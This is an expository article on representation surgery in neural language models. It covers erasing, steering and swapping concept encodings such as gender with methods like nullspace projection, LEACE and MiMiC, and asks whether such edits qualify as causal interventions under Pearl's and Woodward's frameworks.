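# Representation Surgery as Causal Intervention in Neural Language Models

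## Language-model representations and causal models: the terms needed

Representation surgery is a family of techniques for editing the internal state of a neural language model. Such a model turns a text into vectors, which are lists of numbers, and computes its output from them. Surgery changes the part of a vector that carries one property of the text, such as the gender of the person it describes, and changes the rest as little as possible. Researchers use it to find out what a model relies on, to steer its behaviour and to reduce bias. They usually describe it in causal terms, calling the edit an "intervention" and its result a "counterfactual".

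In one such edit, Avitan, Cotterell and colleagues (2024), in *Intervention Lens*, took a short biography of a male lawyer, Barry Wax, changed the gender that its vector encoded, and used a second network to turn the edited vector back into text, which now introduced a "Ms. Wax". The edit changed the text, but this doesn't by itself show that gender caused the change. The researchers edited numbers in the vector, not Wax's gender or the original biography, and assumed that those numbers encode gender and little else. They say that they use causal language informally. Whether anyone could use it strictly depends on what a representation is and on what "intervention" means in the theory the term comes from.

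### From text to next-word probabilities

Training gives a language model one task, which is to predict the next word. Millière (2024), in *Language Models as Models of Language*, describes the procedure. The network receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next word. The training program compares this prediction with the word that actually follows, then adjusts the network's parameters in the direction that would have made the error smaller. (Strictly, the units are tokens, which are words or pieces of words: GPT-3 splits "linguistics" into "ling", "u" and "istics".)

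Almost all current models are transformers, networks built from a stack of similar layers. The first step gives each token a starting vector of $d$ numbers, $h_0$. Every layer then adds two terms to the vector at each position. In the notation of Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, which omits a rescaling step called layer normalisation,

$$h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_\ell = h'_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell).$$

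The attention term brings in information from other positions, so the vector at a verb can contain the grammatical number of a subject ten words earlier. The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) term, computed by a small network inside the layer, transforms the vector at each position separately. Each layer adds both terms to the vector it receives, so the vector after layer $\ell$ equals the starting vector plus the contributions of all layers so far, a running sum called the residual stream.

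A representation is any such vector, meaning the numbers that a network computes at a given layer for a text or for one position in it. A transformer that predicts text has one representation for every token at every layer. GTR-base, the network that encoded Barry Wax's biography, is a related model that averages its last-layer vectors into a single representation of the whole text. It does not predict the next word, so the experiment needed a second network to do that.

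To get from the last representation $h$ to a prediction, a language model multiplies it by a matrix $E$ with one row per token and adds a fixed vector $b$. As Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues (2024), in *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation from Language Models*, write it,

$$p(w \mid \text{text so far}) = \mathrm{softmax}(E h + b)_w .$$

The entries of $Eh + b$ are scores, one for each token. The softmax raises $e$ to the power of each score and divides by the sum of these powers, so the results are positive and sum to one. In a vocabulary of two tokens where "he" scores 2 and "she" scores 0, "he" gets probability $e^2/(e^2+1)$, or about 0.88. The text so far affects these probabilities only through the final $h$, so editing $h$ or an earlier vector that feeds into it can change them.

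### Concepts, directions and probes

In work on representation surgery, a concept is a property that people can name and that varies between texts, such as gender, grammatical number or sentiment. Avitan and colleagues treat it formally as a function that assigns each string one of two values, which they acknowledge is a simplification. Barez and colleagues use the word more broadly, for any reusable unit of information, including units that people have no name for. Surgery needs the narrower sense because someone has to label the texts, for example as male or female, before anyone can look for the difference in the vectors.

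The encoding of a concept is the part of a representation that carries its value. Most methods assume that this part has a very simple shape, namely a direction. *Do You CARE to Generalize?* (2026) gives the assumption in a compact form:

$$h(x) = b + \sum_{j} \alpha_j(x)\, v_j .$$

Here $b$ is a constant vector, the $v_j$ are nearly perpendicular directions of length one, and the coefficient $\alpha_j(x)$ is the amount of property $j$ in text $x$. If a concept has the single direction $v$, then one can measure it with $\hat\alpha = (h - b)^\top v$ and set it to a new amount $\alpha'$ with

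$$h' = h + (\alpha' - \hat\alpha)\, v .$$

For a two-dimensional example, let $b = 0$, $v = (0.6, 0.8)$ and $h = (2, 1)$. The measured amount is $0.6 \cdot 2 + 0.8 \cdot 1 = 2$. To change it to $-1$, we subtract $3v$ from $h$, which gives $h' = (0.2, -1.4)$. The component along the perpendicular direction $(0.8, -0.6)$ is 1 for both $h$ and $h'$, so the edit does not change it. A concept may also need several directions, which together span its concept subspace.

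The linear representation hypothesis is the claim that networks encode concepts this way. The strong form says this is true of all concepts, and the weak form limits the claim to some. The evidence favours the weak form. *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility* (2025) lists truth, sentiment, refusal and harmfulness among the concepts that researchers have found to be encoded linearly, but also notes that some high-level features need a non-linear structure. Barez and colleagues conclude that the hypothesis is a useful approximation in some settings but not a universal law.

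It also combines two separable properties. The first is that an observer can use the direction to read the concept from the vector. The second is that adding more of the direction should make the concept more likely to show in the output. *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026) includes this second condition in its formal definition. Being able to read the concept from the vector does not establish that adding the direction has this effect.

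The standard tool for reading representations is a probe, which is a small classifier. Researchers run labelled texts through the network, record the vectors at some layer, and train the classifier to predict the label from the vector. If it does well on texts it has not seen, the vectors contain information about the label. But a probe can also score highly by memorising which words go with which label, so researchers compare its accuracy on the real labels with its accuracy on a control task, in which word types are given random labels (*Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, 2026).

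Even if a representation contains the information, the network may not use it. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) gives a small example. The network takes three numbers $i, j, k$ as input, and its three hidden units compute $i+j$, $i+j+k$ and $k$. The output weights on these units are 0, 1 and 0. For the input 1, 2, 3, the units hold 3, 6 and 3, and the output is 6. A probe on the first unit recovers $i+j$ without error on every input, but setting that unit to 1,000 would leave the output at 6.

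The same gap appears in large models, though less cleanly. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, studied a probe for truth in Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, an open model from Google. The model was instructed to deceive while answering "True" or "False" to factual statements. They split its vectors into features with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites a representation as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. They ranked the features by how closely each lined up with the probe, and separately by how strongly the model's answer responded to small changes in each feature. The top 100 features on each list had 12 in common. Removing 16 features that were high on both lists flipped 13% of the answers, and removing 54 flipped 27%. Removing an equal number of features that only the probe weighted heavily flipped 6%, and removing random ones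 flipped 1%.

The ordering looks solid, but the size of the gap is less certain. When Tiwari and colleagues chose the features on half of the statements and measured the effect on the other half, the three figures were 12%, 8.5% and 1%. The probe's own features therefore have some effect on the answer, but they are a poor guide to what changes it. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) recommends using probes only to generate hypotheses, which interventions must then confirm.

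### Causal models and interventions

"Intervention" has an exact meaning in a causal model. A causal model is a set of variables, each computed from others by an equation called its mechanism. For example, a model of patients with kidney stones might have three variables: stone size $S$, treatment $T$ and recovery $R$.

$$S := U_S, \qquad T := f_T(S, U_T), \qquad R := f_R(S, T, U_R)$$

The $U$ terms stand for everything the model leaves out, such as chance or a particular doctor's habits. The sign $:=$ means that the right side of an equation determines the left, and not the reverse. Stone size helps determine the treatment, but changing the treatment does not change the size the stone had beforehand. The model corresponds to a graph with arrows from $S$ to $T$, from $S$ to $R$ and from $T$ to $R$, where each arrow runs from a variable to one it helps determine. A neural network fits this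 format easily, with its vectors as variables and its layers as mechanisms. Its internal computation involves no chance, so Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Abstraction*, define causal models without the $U$ terms.

An intervention replaces the equation of a chosen variable. To give everyone treatment A, we replace $T := f_T(S, U_T)$ with $T := A$, which is written $do(T = A)$. The other equations stay the same, a property that *Interventionist Counterfactuals on Causal Teams* (2019) calls invariance or modularity. Without this property, we would learn little from the intervention, since a change in recovery could come from another mechanism that had shifted at the same time.

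Real data on 700 patients show how far intervening can depart from observing. *Causal Confirmation Measures* (2023) gives these recovery rates, with the number of patients in brackets:

| | Treatment A | Treatment B |
|---|---|---|
| Small stones | 93% (87) | 87% (270) |
| Large stones | 73% (263) | 69% (80) |
| All patients | 78% (350) | 83% (350) |

Treatment A did better than treatment B for both small and large stones, but worse overall. This happened because doctors tended to give B, the newer and less aggressive treatment, to patients with small stones, which are easier to treat with either treatment, as *Causal inference methods for systematic reviews* notes. Among patients on B, 77% had small stones, compared with 25% of those on A. Stone size is a confounder, a common cause of the treatment and the outcome, and it produces an association between them that is not an effect of the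 treatment.

Intervening removes that association. Under $do(T = A)$ the treatment no longer depends on stone size, so the patients on A have the same mix of stones as the whole group, 51% small and 49% large. Their expected recovery rate is

$$0.51 \cdot 0.93 + 0.49 \cdot 0.73 \approx 0.832 ,$$

and the same sum for B gives 0.782. *Causal Inference in medicine and in health policy, a summary* (2021) reaches these two figures by this route. The order has reversed: A now leads by five percentage points. The calculation is only as good as the graph, however. If some further common cause were at work, such as the patients' age, then correcting for stone size alone could still give the wrong answer. A probe's accuracy belongs with the bottom row of the table, because it records what goes together while all the mechanisms run as usual.

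Setting $T$ to A for everyone is a hard intervention, which fixes the variable at a constant and deletes every arrow into it. A soft intervention replaces the variable's equation with a new one that may still depend on the variable's causes. A hospital rule that gives A to patients with large stones and B to those with small ones is soft, since treatment still depends on stone size. About 80% would recover under this rule, by the rates in the table. Geiger and colleagues illustrate the difference with a variable $X$ that runs from 0 to 9 and a second variable $Y$, which is true when $X > 5$. Setting $Y$ to "true" is a hard intervention, after which $Y$ no longer depends on $X$. Replacing the rule with "true when $X \le 5$" is a soft intervention.

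Papers differ somewhat on where hard interventions end and soft ones begin. A randomised trial assigns treatments by lot, so $T$ has no fixed value, but stone size doesn't influence it either. *Interventional Experiment Design for Causal Structure Learning* (2019) counts this as hard because it defines hard interventions by the cutting of arrows. Geiger and colleagues also add a more general operation, the "interventional", which builds a variable's new equation from its old one. For example, it can negate whatever the old equation gives. Applying this negation once to $Y$ has the same result as the soft intervention above, and applying it twice restores the original model. A second hard or soft intervention on a variable instead overwrites the first.

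Observing and intervening are the two lowest levels of a hierarchy that Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2021) named after the computer scientist Judea Pearl in *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*. Each level requires more detailed information than the one below it, according to *Complete Identification Methods for the Causal Hierarchy* (Shpitser and Pearl, 2008).

- Association, $P(y \mid x)$, concerns how often an outcome occurs among the cases in which $X$ happens to have a certain value: what share of the patients who received A recovered.
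- Intervention, $P(y \mid do(x))$, concerns how often the outcome would occur if someone set $X$ to that value: what share would recover if everyone received A.
- Counterfactuals, $P(y_x \mid x', y')$, concern what would have happened in a case already observed had $X$ been different: whether this patient, who received B and did not recover, would have recovered on A, which even complete knowledge of the effects of interventions does not in general settle.

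## How a concept's encoding is erased, shifted or swapped

Avitan and colleagues treat each form of representation surgery as a function $f$ that turns a representation $h$ into a new one, $h' = f(h)$, from which the network or a separate decoder continues. They describe erasure, which removes information about a concept, and steering, which moves the vector towards those of texts with another value of the concept. Researchers also use swapping, which gives the vector the concept's value from another text. These edits are all meant to be minimal, but the methods differ in what they minimise.

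### One vector, three edits

We again use the vector $h = (2, 1)$, with $u = (0.6, 0.8)$ as the concept direction and $v = (0.8, -0.6)$ perpendicular to it, so $h = 2u + v$. In this example, the concept is gender, and male biographies tend to have positive $u$-coordinates and female ones negative. For the swap, we also need a second text, with the vector $s = -u + 3v = (1.8, -2.6)$.

| Edit | Formula | Result for $h = 2u + v$ | New $u$-coordinate | The same for a text at $4u + v$ |
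|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erase | $h - (u^\top h)\,u$ | $(0.8, -0.6)$ | 0 | 0 |
| Steer | $h - 1.5\,u$ | $(1.1, -0.2)$ | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| Swap | $h + (u^\top s - u^\top h)\,u$ | $(0.2, -1.4)$ | −1 | −1 |

The two numbers in $h$ are the activations of two neurons, and each of these edits changes both. In terms of $u$ and $v$, however, each edit changes only the $u$-coordinate and leaves the $v$-coordinate at 1. Whether an edit looks surgical therefore depends on the axes we use to measure it.

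Erasing and swapping set the $u$-coordinate to a fixed value, regardless of where it started. Steering shifts it by a fixed amount, so a strongly male text stays more male than a weakly male one. Here the shift is too small to move either text across zero.

If a concept needs several directions, we collect them as the perpendicular, unit-length columns of a matrix $U$, and the swap becomes $h' = h + UU^\top(s - h)$. The change is minimal in the sense that nothing outside the subspace moves. The new value is also one that the network computed for some text, which may not be true of zero. The right subspace is hard to find, and researchers often learn it from data.

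### Erasure by repeated projection

Iterative nullspace projection, which Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020) introduced in *Null It Out*, finds the directions to remove by training classifiers:

1. Train a linear classifier with weight vector $w$ to predict the concept from the vectors.
2. Replace every vector $x$ by $x - \dfrac{w^\top x}{w^\top w}\,w$, so that $w$ gives the same score to all of them.
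3. Train a new classifier on the projected vectors, and repeat until no classifier beats guessing the most common label.

Each round moves a vector to the nearest point where its product with the current classifier's weights is zero. The change is minimal in this sense within each round, but the total change over all rounds may still be large. For a concept with two values, each round removes one dimension from the representation.

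Ravfogel and colleagues tried this on GloVe, a set of word vectors older than today's language models. A linear classifier's accuracy at separating male-associated from female-associated words fell from 100% to 54.4% after ten rounds and 49.3% after 35. Removing ten hand-picked directions instead, such as "he" minus "she", left it at 80.7%. But a small neural network still recovered gender with 85% accuracy after 35 rounds, because the method removes only information that a linear classifier can use.

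It also removes more than it needs to. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) compared the 35 rounds with a single projection that removes the difference between the two class means. The single projection protected gender about as well against linear classifiers and disturbed the neighbourhoods of other words less.

### LEACE: erasure with the least squared change

A theorem in *LEACE* (2023) explains why one projection can be enough. A linear classifier cannot do better than a constant guess if, and only if, all classes have the same mean vector. Equal means suffice because of what happens when every vector is replaced by the mean of its class. The average score that a linear classifier gives to each class stays the same, and if the loss function is convex, as in logistic regression, the expected loss cannot rise. If the class means are equal, the replacement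 also makes all the vectors identical, so the classifier can do no better than a constant guess. Its loss on the original vectors therefore cannot be lower than that of a constant guess.

An eraser therefore only has to make the class means equal. Many functions do this, including the useless one that maps every vector to zero. LEACE (least-squares concept erasure) is the one among affine functions, those of the form $Px + b$, that changes the vectors least in mean squared distance:

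$$r(x) = x - W^{+} P_{W\Sigma_{XZ}} W\,(x - \mathbb{E}[X]).$$

The matrix $W$ whitens the data, rescaling them so that they vary equally in all directions, and $W^+$ undoes this. $\Sigma_{XZ}$ contains the covariances between the vector's entries and the concept labels, and $P_{W\Sigma_{XZ}}$ projects onto the directions that these covariances span after whitening. The formula centres and whitens the vector, picks out the part that covaries with the concept, converts that part back to the original scale and subtracts it from the original vector.

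For a concept with two values this simplifies. With $\delta$ for the difference between the class means, $\mu$ for the overall mean and $\Sigma$ for the covariance matrix,

$$r(x) = x - \frac{\delta^\top \Sigma^{+}(x - \mu)}{\delta^\top \Sigma^{+}\delta}\;\delta .$$

Every vector moves along $\delta$, and the covariances determine how far. Suppose that in our example the class means differ only along $u$, the overall mean is zero, and the $u$- and $v$-coordinates are uncorrelated. LEACE then gives the same result as plain projection, $(0.8, -0.6)$. Gaintseva, Stepanov and colleagues (2026) prove more generally in *MidSteer* that projecting out the steering direction is equivalent to LEACE when the data are already centred and whitened.

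Now suppose the coordinates are correlated, with variance 2 along $u$, variance 1 along $v$ and covariance 1. The best linear prediction of a text's $u$-coordinate from its $v$-coordinate is then equal to the $v$-coordinate, which is 1 for $h$. LEACE subtracts only the difference between the $u$-coordinate and this prediction, so $h$ becomes $u + v = (1.4, 0.2)$ and keeps a $u$-coordinate of 1. Linear classifiers can't use this remaining $u$-coordinate to tell men from women, because it comes from the $v$-coordinate, which has the same average for both. The mean squared change is 1, half that of plain projection.

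The difference in dimensions removed is larger in real networks. *LEACE* also reports erasing part of speech (18 tags) from the vectors of BERT, a 2018 language model. After twenty rounds of nullspace projection had removed 360 dimensions, classifiers could still predict the tags better than chance. LEACE reduced them to chance by removing 17 dimensions.

LEACE prevents linear predictors from recovering the concept if they are trained with a convex loss on data distributed like those used to fit the eraser. The common shorthand, "no linear classifier can recover the concept", is slightly too strong. For example, three male texts might have $u$-coordinates −2, 1 and 1, while three female texts are all at 0. Both groups average 0, so logistic regression learns nothing from the coordinate. But a threshold at 0.5 classifies five of the six texts correctly, and the male text has the higher coordinate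 in two thirds of male–female pairs. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) makes the general point about ranking that equal class means do not make every linear score uninformative. A non-linear rule, such as "male if the coordinate is far from 0", classifies all six correctly.

The guarantee also covers only the dataset as a whole, so gender may be unreadable across all biographies and still readable among nurses, as Ravfogel and colleagues noted for their own method. This probably matters in practice. After LEACE erased gender from BERT's vectors of the biographies, a linear classifier's accuracy at predicting profession fell from 79.3% to 77.3%. The gap between men and women in how often it identified their profession correctly fell from 0.198 to 0.084. When the researchers refitted the classifier on the erased vectors, the gap rose to 0.158, although gender was still linearly unreadable overall.

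*Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* (2025) aims to keep the squared distance small, but also requires the vectors' covariance with a chosen task, such as predicting the profession, to stay exactly the same. The edit may then move the vectors further, but it protects the information the user chose to keep.

Stopping non-linear classifiers is harder. *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* (Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti, 2026) trains a series of encoders that gradually reduce the statistical dependence between vector and concept. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham, 2026) jointly trains an encoder $e$ to produce a code $z = e(h)$ that is independent of gender and a decoder $d$ to rebuild $h$ from $z$ and the gender label. Since $z$ may look nothing like $h$, minimal change here means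 keeping as much information as possible about everything except gender, rather than staying a short distance from $h$.

On BERT's vectors of the biographies, Simai and colleagues reduced gender accuracy to about 56%, roughly chance, and kept profession accuracy at about 74%. At the same level of erasure, Obliviator kept profession accuracy at about 56%, or 61% when its training included the profession labels. These results are strong but experimental. The accompanying proof assumes perfect reconstruction, perfect independence of $z$ from gender, and a concept that is independent of everything else in the text. The last assumption fails here because gender and profession are not independent in these biographies.

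### Steering towards another class

Erasure is unsuitable for some purposes. Users want a model to write harmless text, but a model that can no longer distinguish toxic from harmless text may well write toxic text more often, as Singh, Ravfogel and colleagues (2024) point out in *Representation Surgery*.

The simplest way to get there is to add a steering vector, usually the difference between the two class means:

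$$h' = h + \alpha\,(\mu_{\text{target}} - \mu_{\text{source}}).$$

Singh and colleagues prove that with $\alpha = 1$ this is the affine edit with the smallest squared change, if only the source texts' vectors move and their mean has to end up at the target mean. These conditions fix the average displacement, and any variation around it adds to the squared distance, so moving every vector by the same amount minimizes that distance.

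Suppose that in our example male texts average 0.75 along $u$ and female texts average −0.75. The female average minus the male average is $-1.5u$, which is the vector added to $h$ in the table. The text started 1.25 above the male average and ends 1.25 above the female average, because steering shifts every text in the group by the same vector.

It also preserves the group's spread, which may differ from that of the target class. MiMiC (minimally modified counterfactuals), the second method of Singh and colleagues, matches both the mean and the covariance:

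$$h' = \mu_t + A\,(h - \mu_s), \qquad A = \Sigma_s^{-1/2}\left(\Sigma_s^{1/2}\,\Sigma_t\,\Sigma_s^{1/2}\right)^{1/2}\Sigma_s^{-1/2},$$

where $s$ stands for the source class and $t$ for the target class. Along a single direction, $A$ is just the ratio of the two standard deviations. If male texts have a standard deviation of 1 along $u$ and female texts 0.4, and the classes do not differ along $v$, then $h$ lands at $-0.75 + 0.4 \cdot 1.25 = -0.25$ along $u$, which is the vector $(0.65, -0.8)$. Among all affine edits that match both statistics, MiMiC has the smallest mean squared change. If both classes follow normal distributions, it is also the cheapest way to transport one distribution onto the other.

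Matching the spread as well as the mean reduced the gender gap and toxicity more than matching the mean alone. With BERT's vectors of the biographies, MiMiC cut the gap between men and women in how often their professions were recognised from 0.155 to 0.093, while LEACE cut it to 0.137 and mean matching to 0.141. Profession accuracy fell from 79.9% to 78.5%. About 52% of an edited biography's 128 nearest neighbours had the same gender label, as expected by chance. On GPT-2 large, a 2019 model, the rate of toxic continuations fell from 0.25 to 0.16 with mean matching and to 0.09 with MiMiC.

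Both methods edit only texts in the source class, so they require a way to identify those texts. For gender, Singh and colleagues used a small network that was right 96.8% of the time. Subtracting the $u$-component twice, $h' = h - 2(u^\top h)\,u$, reflects $h$ to $(-0.4, -2.2)$ and makes male texts female, but when applied to every text it also makes female texts male. Gaintseva and colleagues derive a one-way alternative, MidSteer, which gives the source concept the covariance with the vectors that the target concept had, again with the least squared change. When they switched toxicity to helpfulness in Llama-2-7B-chat, the average toxicity score fell from 0.371 to 0.281 and the scores for unrelated concepts held steady. Reflection at the same strength setting did not reduce toxicity and badly damaged the unrelated concepts.

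The strength $\alpha$ is a further choice, and the least-squares theory covers only $\alpha = 1$. *In-Distribution Steering* (2025) picks the largest $\alpha$ that keeps the vector within the range typical of the target class.

Simai and colleagues can also steer with their decoder by giving it the code $z$ with the other concept value. In Qwen2.5-7B, a 2024 model, they compared methods at strengths that kept the text equally close to the topic of its prompt. Their method reduced average toxicity from 0.163 to 0.074, compared with 0.078 for MiMiC and 0.095 for plain mean matching. Its advantage over MiMiC is modest and mostly in fluency.

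It is still unclear whether steering works better than prompting. *Steer Like the LLM* (2026) trains an edit to imitate the internal changes that a prompt produces. This method beat prompting and set a record on AxBench, a benchmark that combines scores for how clearly a text expresses a concept, how fluent it is and how relevant it is to the prompt. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, then tested 23 methods, including this one, and also measured mathematics, knowledge, safety and other abilities. Every steering method that expressed the concept more strongly than their prompting baseline also did more damage to other abilities. They used two fairly small models from 2024, so the trade-off may differ in current models.

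### Biographies before and after surgery

All these scores come from classifiers or automatic judges. Avitan and colleagues, whose edit changed "Barry Wax" to "Ms. Wax", wanted to see what an edit does to a text, so they decoded the edited vectors back into text. The decoding network generates a first guess at the text, encodes it, compares the result with the target vector, and revises the guess. The researchers also decoded unedited vectors to measure how much decoding alone distorts the text.

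Five annotators then judged whether the subject of each text was male, female or unclear. Each row below is based on 100 judgements. MiMiC+ is MiMiC with an extra push towards the target class.

| Edit | Read as male before | Read as male after | Read as female after | Unclear after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiMiC, female to male | 3% | 82% | 17% | 1% |
| MiMiC, male to female | 90% | 9% | 86% | 5% |
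| MiMiC+, female to male | 12% | 84% | 16% | 0% |
| MiMiC+, male to female | 91% | 9% | 88% | 3% |
| LEACE, female texts | 11% | 66% | 26% | 8% |
| LEACE, male texts | 92% | 64% | 32% | 4% |

MiMiC usually has the intended effect, and the extra push adds little. The texts also remain fluent as measured automatically by perplexity, which is lower for text that a language model predicts better. Under Mistral 7B, perplexity was 18.2 for unedited reconstructions and between 18.3 and 19.1 after the edits. The originals scored 22.6, so decoding seems to make the prose blander, and the edits seem to have little further effect.

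The human judgements are less favourable. When MiMiC edited biographies from female to male, annotators found the original more readable in 71 of 100 comparisons and the edited text more readable in 21. On grammar, Avitan and colleagues report no significant preference for the original, but their test counts ties against the original. When annotators saw a grammatical difference in this condition, they chose the original 37 times and the edited text 6 times. Some of this loss in quality must come from the decoding, since annotators compared the edited texts with the original biographies, not with unedited reconstructions.

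When MiMiC shifted vectors from male to female, the decoded text changed in more than pronouns and names. Words such as "maternal", "newborn" and "domestic" became more frequent, and "enterprise" and "hardware" less so. Shifting vectors from female to male made "developer" and "managers" more frequent, and "caring" and "classrooms" less so. These frequencies are relative to text decoded from unedited vectors, so general decoding errors cannot explain the changes. "Dr." also often became "Ms.", and in one biography a paediatrician certified by the American Board of Pediatrics became a woman certified by an academy of nurse practitioners. But the decoder may have filled in stereotyped details once the vector indicated a woman, and Avitan and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot fully separate the decoder's contribution from that of the edit.

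After LEACE erasure, a text's original gender hardly affected how annotators read it. They read 66% of the originally female texts and 64% of the originally male ones as male. Few of the texts became neutral, however. LEACE makes the two groups' means coincide, but the decoder still has to write "he" or "she", and it wrote "he" about twice as often as "she". In the two-dimensional example, erasure sets the $u$-coordinate to 0, but the decoder may not treat 0 as "no gender". If it switches from "she" to "he" at −0.3, then 0 is a mildly male value. To produce texts of unclear gender, one would have to steer towards the vectors of such texts, but this dataset labels every biography as either male or female.

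## Why such an edit resembles a causal intervention

Avitan and colleagues write that representation surgery "resembles a causal intervention" because it changes the encoding of one concept and keeps the rest of the representation as similar as possible. Written out in full, the argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. A network's forward pass, the computation that leads from the input text to the output, is a causal model, and we know all of its equations.
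2. Surgery replaces one mechanism in this model and leaves the later ones in place.
3. What surgery replaces is the encoding of the concept, not of something that merely correlates with it.
4. The rest of the representation stays as it was.
5. Therefore the change in the output is the concept's effect.

Premises 1 and 2 are mostly true. Premise 3 is an empirical claim that researchers have to establish separately for each concept. Premise 4 is doubtful because, in the paediatrician example, her certificate changed along with her gender. Even if all four premises are true, the conclusion is ambiguous.

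### Known equations, and one of them replaced

Premise 1 is more secure than most causal claims. In the kidney-stone example, nobody knew the equation for recovery, so researchers estimated the treatment's effect from 700 patients and had to hope that stone size was the only confounder. When a network's weights are public, the equation for every layer is known, and anyone can run the same text through the network twice and change one vector in the second run. Everything upstream of the edit is then identical in both runs, so no confounder can explain a difference in the output.

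The variables in these equations are vectors, however, and none of them is gender. To include gender, one has to extend the model backwards, from the text to what the text is about. Feder, Oved and colleagues (2021), in *CausaLM*, do this with the equation

$$X = g(C_0, C_1, \dots, C_k, \varepsilon_X),$$

where the $C_j$ are concepts, such as the gender of the person described, $X$ is the text, and $\varepsilon_X$ stands for chance. The network's own equations take over once $X$ exists. But nobody can write down $g$, the process that turns facts about a person and the habits of a writer into a biography. Feder and colleagues also have to assume that one concept can change while all the others stay put. Premise 1 therefore covers only the stretch from text to output.

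Premise 2 depends on how researchers carry out the edit. Normally, layer $\ell$ computes $h_\ell := F_\ell(h_{\ell-1})$. Surgery with the function $f$ changes this to $h_\ell := f(F_\ell(h_{\ell-1}))$ and leaves the equations of the layers above unchanged. An intervention requires this modularity, which is much easier to achieve in software than in medicine.

Not all work in this area meets the requirement. CausaLM trains a second copy of BERT with an adversarial objective that penalises the network whenever a classifier can predict gender from its vectors. Another objective keeps a control concept, such as race, predictable. A new classifier then learns its task from the new vectors, and Feder and colleagues compare the outputs of the old and new systems. The two networks may differ in every equation, so this isn't an intervention on one mechanism, though the comparison can still be informative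 about gender.

Because the edit leaves a transformer's later layers in place, a later layer may use attention to restore the information that the edit removed. For example, if we erase the subject's grammatical number from the vector at a verb, the vector at the subject still contains it. An edit that has no effect is therefore weak evidence that the network doesn't use the information.

### Woodward's conditions

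Causal models define an intervention by what it does to the equations. The philosopher James Woodward, in *Making Things Happen* (2003), asks instead what a process has to be like to count as an intervention at all. Let $X$ be the supposed cause, $Y$ the supposed effect, and $I$ the process that changes $X$. Then $I$ is an intervention on $X$ with respect to $Y$ under four conditions:

- $I$ causes $X$.
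- $I$ acts as a switch: when $I$ takes certain values, $X$ depends on $I$ alone and no longer on its other causes.
- Every causal path from $I$ to $Y$ goes through $X$.
- $I$ is statistically independent of any cause of $Y$ that acts along a path that bypasses $X$.

A coin toss that decides which patients get a drug usually meets all of these conditions. But if the patients know whether they got the drug, and optimism helps some of them recover, the toss also affects recovery by a path that bypasses the drug.

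For surgery, $I$ is the edit and $Y$ is the output. Whether the edit qualifies depends on what we take $X$ to be.

Suppose first that $X$ is the whole vector at some layer. The edit changes this vector and affects the output only through it. Researchers run the same text with and without the edit, so the other causes of the output are the same in both runs. The one difficulty is Woodward's requirement that an intervention stop $X$ from depending on its other causes. Replacing the vector with one from another text meets this requirement, but steering does not, because the steered vector $h + \alpha v$ still depends on the input through $h$. Steering is therefore what causal modelers call a soft intervention, which Woodward's definition excludes.

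Now let $X$ be the encoding of gender, which is the $u$-coordinate in our two-dimensional example. Plain projection and swapping act as switches here, because they set the coordinate to a value that doesn't depend on the text. They are hard interventions on that coordinate only, and it becomes a variable only after a change of axes. LEACE does not fully act as a switch when the coordinates correlate, because the remaining $u$-coordinate then depends on the $v$-coordinate. The requirement about paths is now much harder to meet. For example, if $u$ also carries a text's formality, the edit affects the output by a path that bypasses gender. We need premises 3 and 4 to rule this out.

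If $X$ is the gender of the person in the text, surgery does not intervene on $X$, because the input biography of Barry Wax still describes a man.

So the argument that surgery intervenes on anything people care about rests largely on premise 3. It also depends on first deciding which numbers count as gender, and Woodward's conditions do not determine that.

### Evidence that the network uses what the edit changes

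A probe cannot show that a network uses the information it encodes. To test for use, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, erased a linguistic property from BERT's last-layer vectors with iterative nullspace projection, then passed the edited vectors to BERT's original word-prediction layer. If prediction accuracy falls, BERT presumably needed the property.

Two controls test whether the fall in accuracy has other causes. The first removes the same number of randomly chosen directions, which shows how much damage comes from deleting any part of the vector. The second gives the correct value of the erased property back to the network as an extra input and retrains the prediction layer. If the accuracy recovers, the loss of that property is enough to explain the damage.

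In the main experiment, BERT could see the word it had to predict, so its accuracy started at about 94%. Erasing named-entity labels, which mark names of people, places and so on, reduced accuracy from 94.0% to 83.1%, while erasing random directions reduced it only to 92.6%. A linear probe could tell whether a word began a phrase with 85.1% accuracy, where always guessing the more common answer would score 59.3%, but erasing this information left word-prediction accuracy at 94.2%. Across the six properties that Elazar and colleagues tested, probe accuracy had almost no correlation with how much erasure reduced word-prediction accuracy.

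Phrase boundaries look like a clear case of information that is present but that the prediction layer does not use, though Elazar and colleagues suggest that earlier layers may already have used it. The case is less clear when BERT cannot see the word. In that setting, erasing information about where phrases end lowered accuracy from 57.7% to 56.2%, while erasing random directions lowered it to 57.3%.

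The positive results were more fragile. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer, 2025) repeated the experiment for three properties and compared nullspace projection with two gentler erasers, LEACE and mean projection. Mean projection removes one difference between means for each label. The table gives word-prediction accuracy after erasure, with the result for an equal number of random directions in brackets. Accuracy without any edit was 94.1%.

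| Eraser | Syntactic relations | Fine parts of speech | Coarse parts of speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nullspace projection (Elazar and colleagues) | 7.1% (12.3%) | 12.3% (56.5%) | 61.9% (89.7%) |
| Nullspace projection (repeated) | 8.7% (4.7%) | 14.6% (4.9%) | 73.0% (90.2%) |
| Mean projection | 79.5% (94.0%) | 65.4% (93.9%) | 86.9% (94.1%) |
| LEACE | 86.8% (93.7%) | 71.0% (94.0%) | 90.2% (94.0%) |

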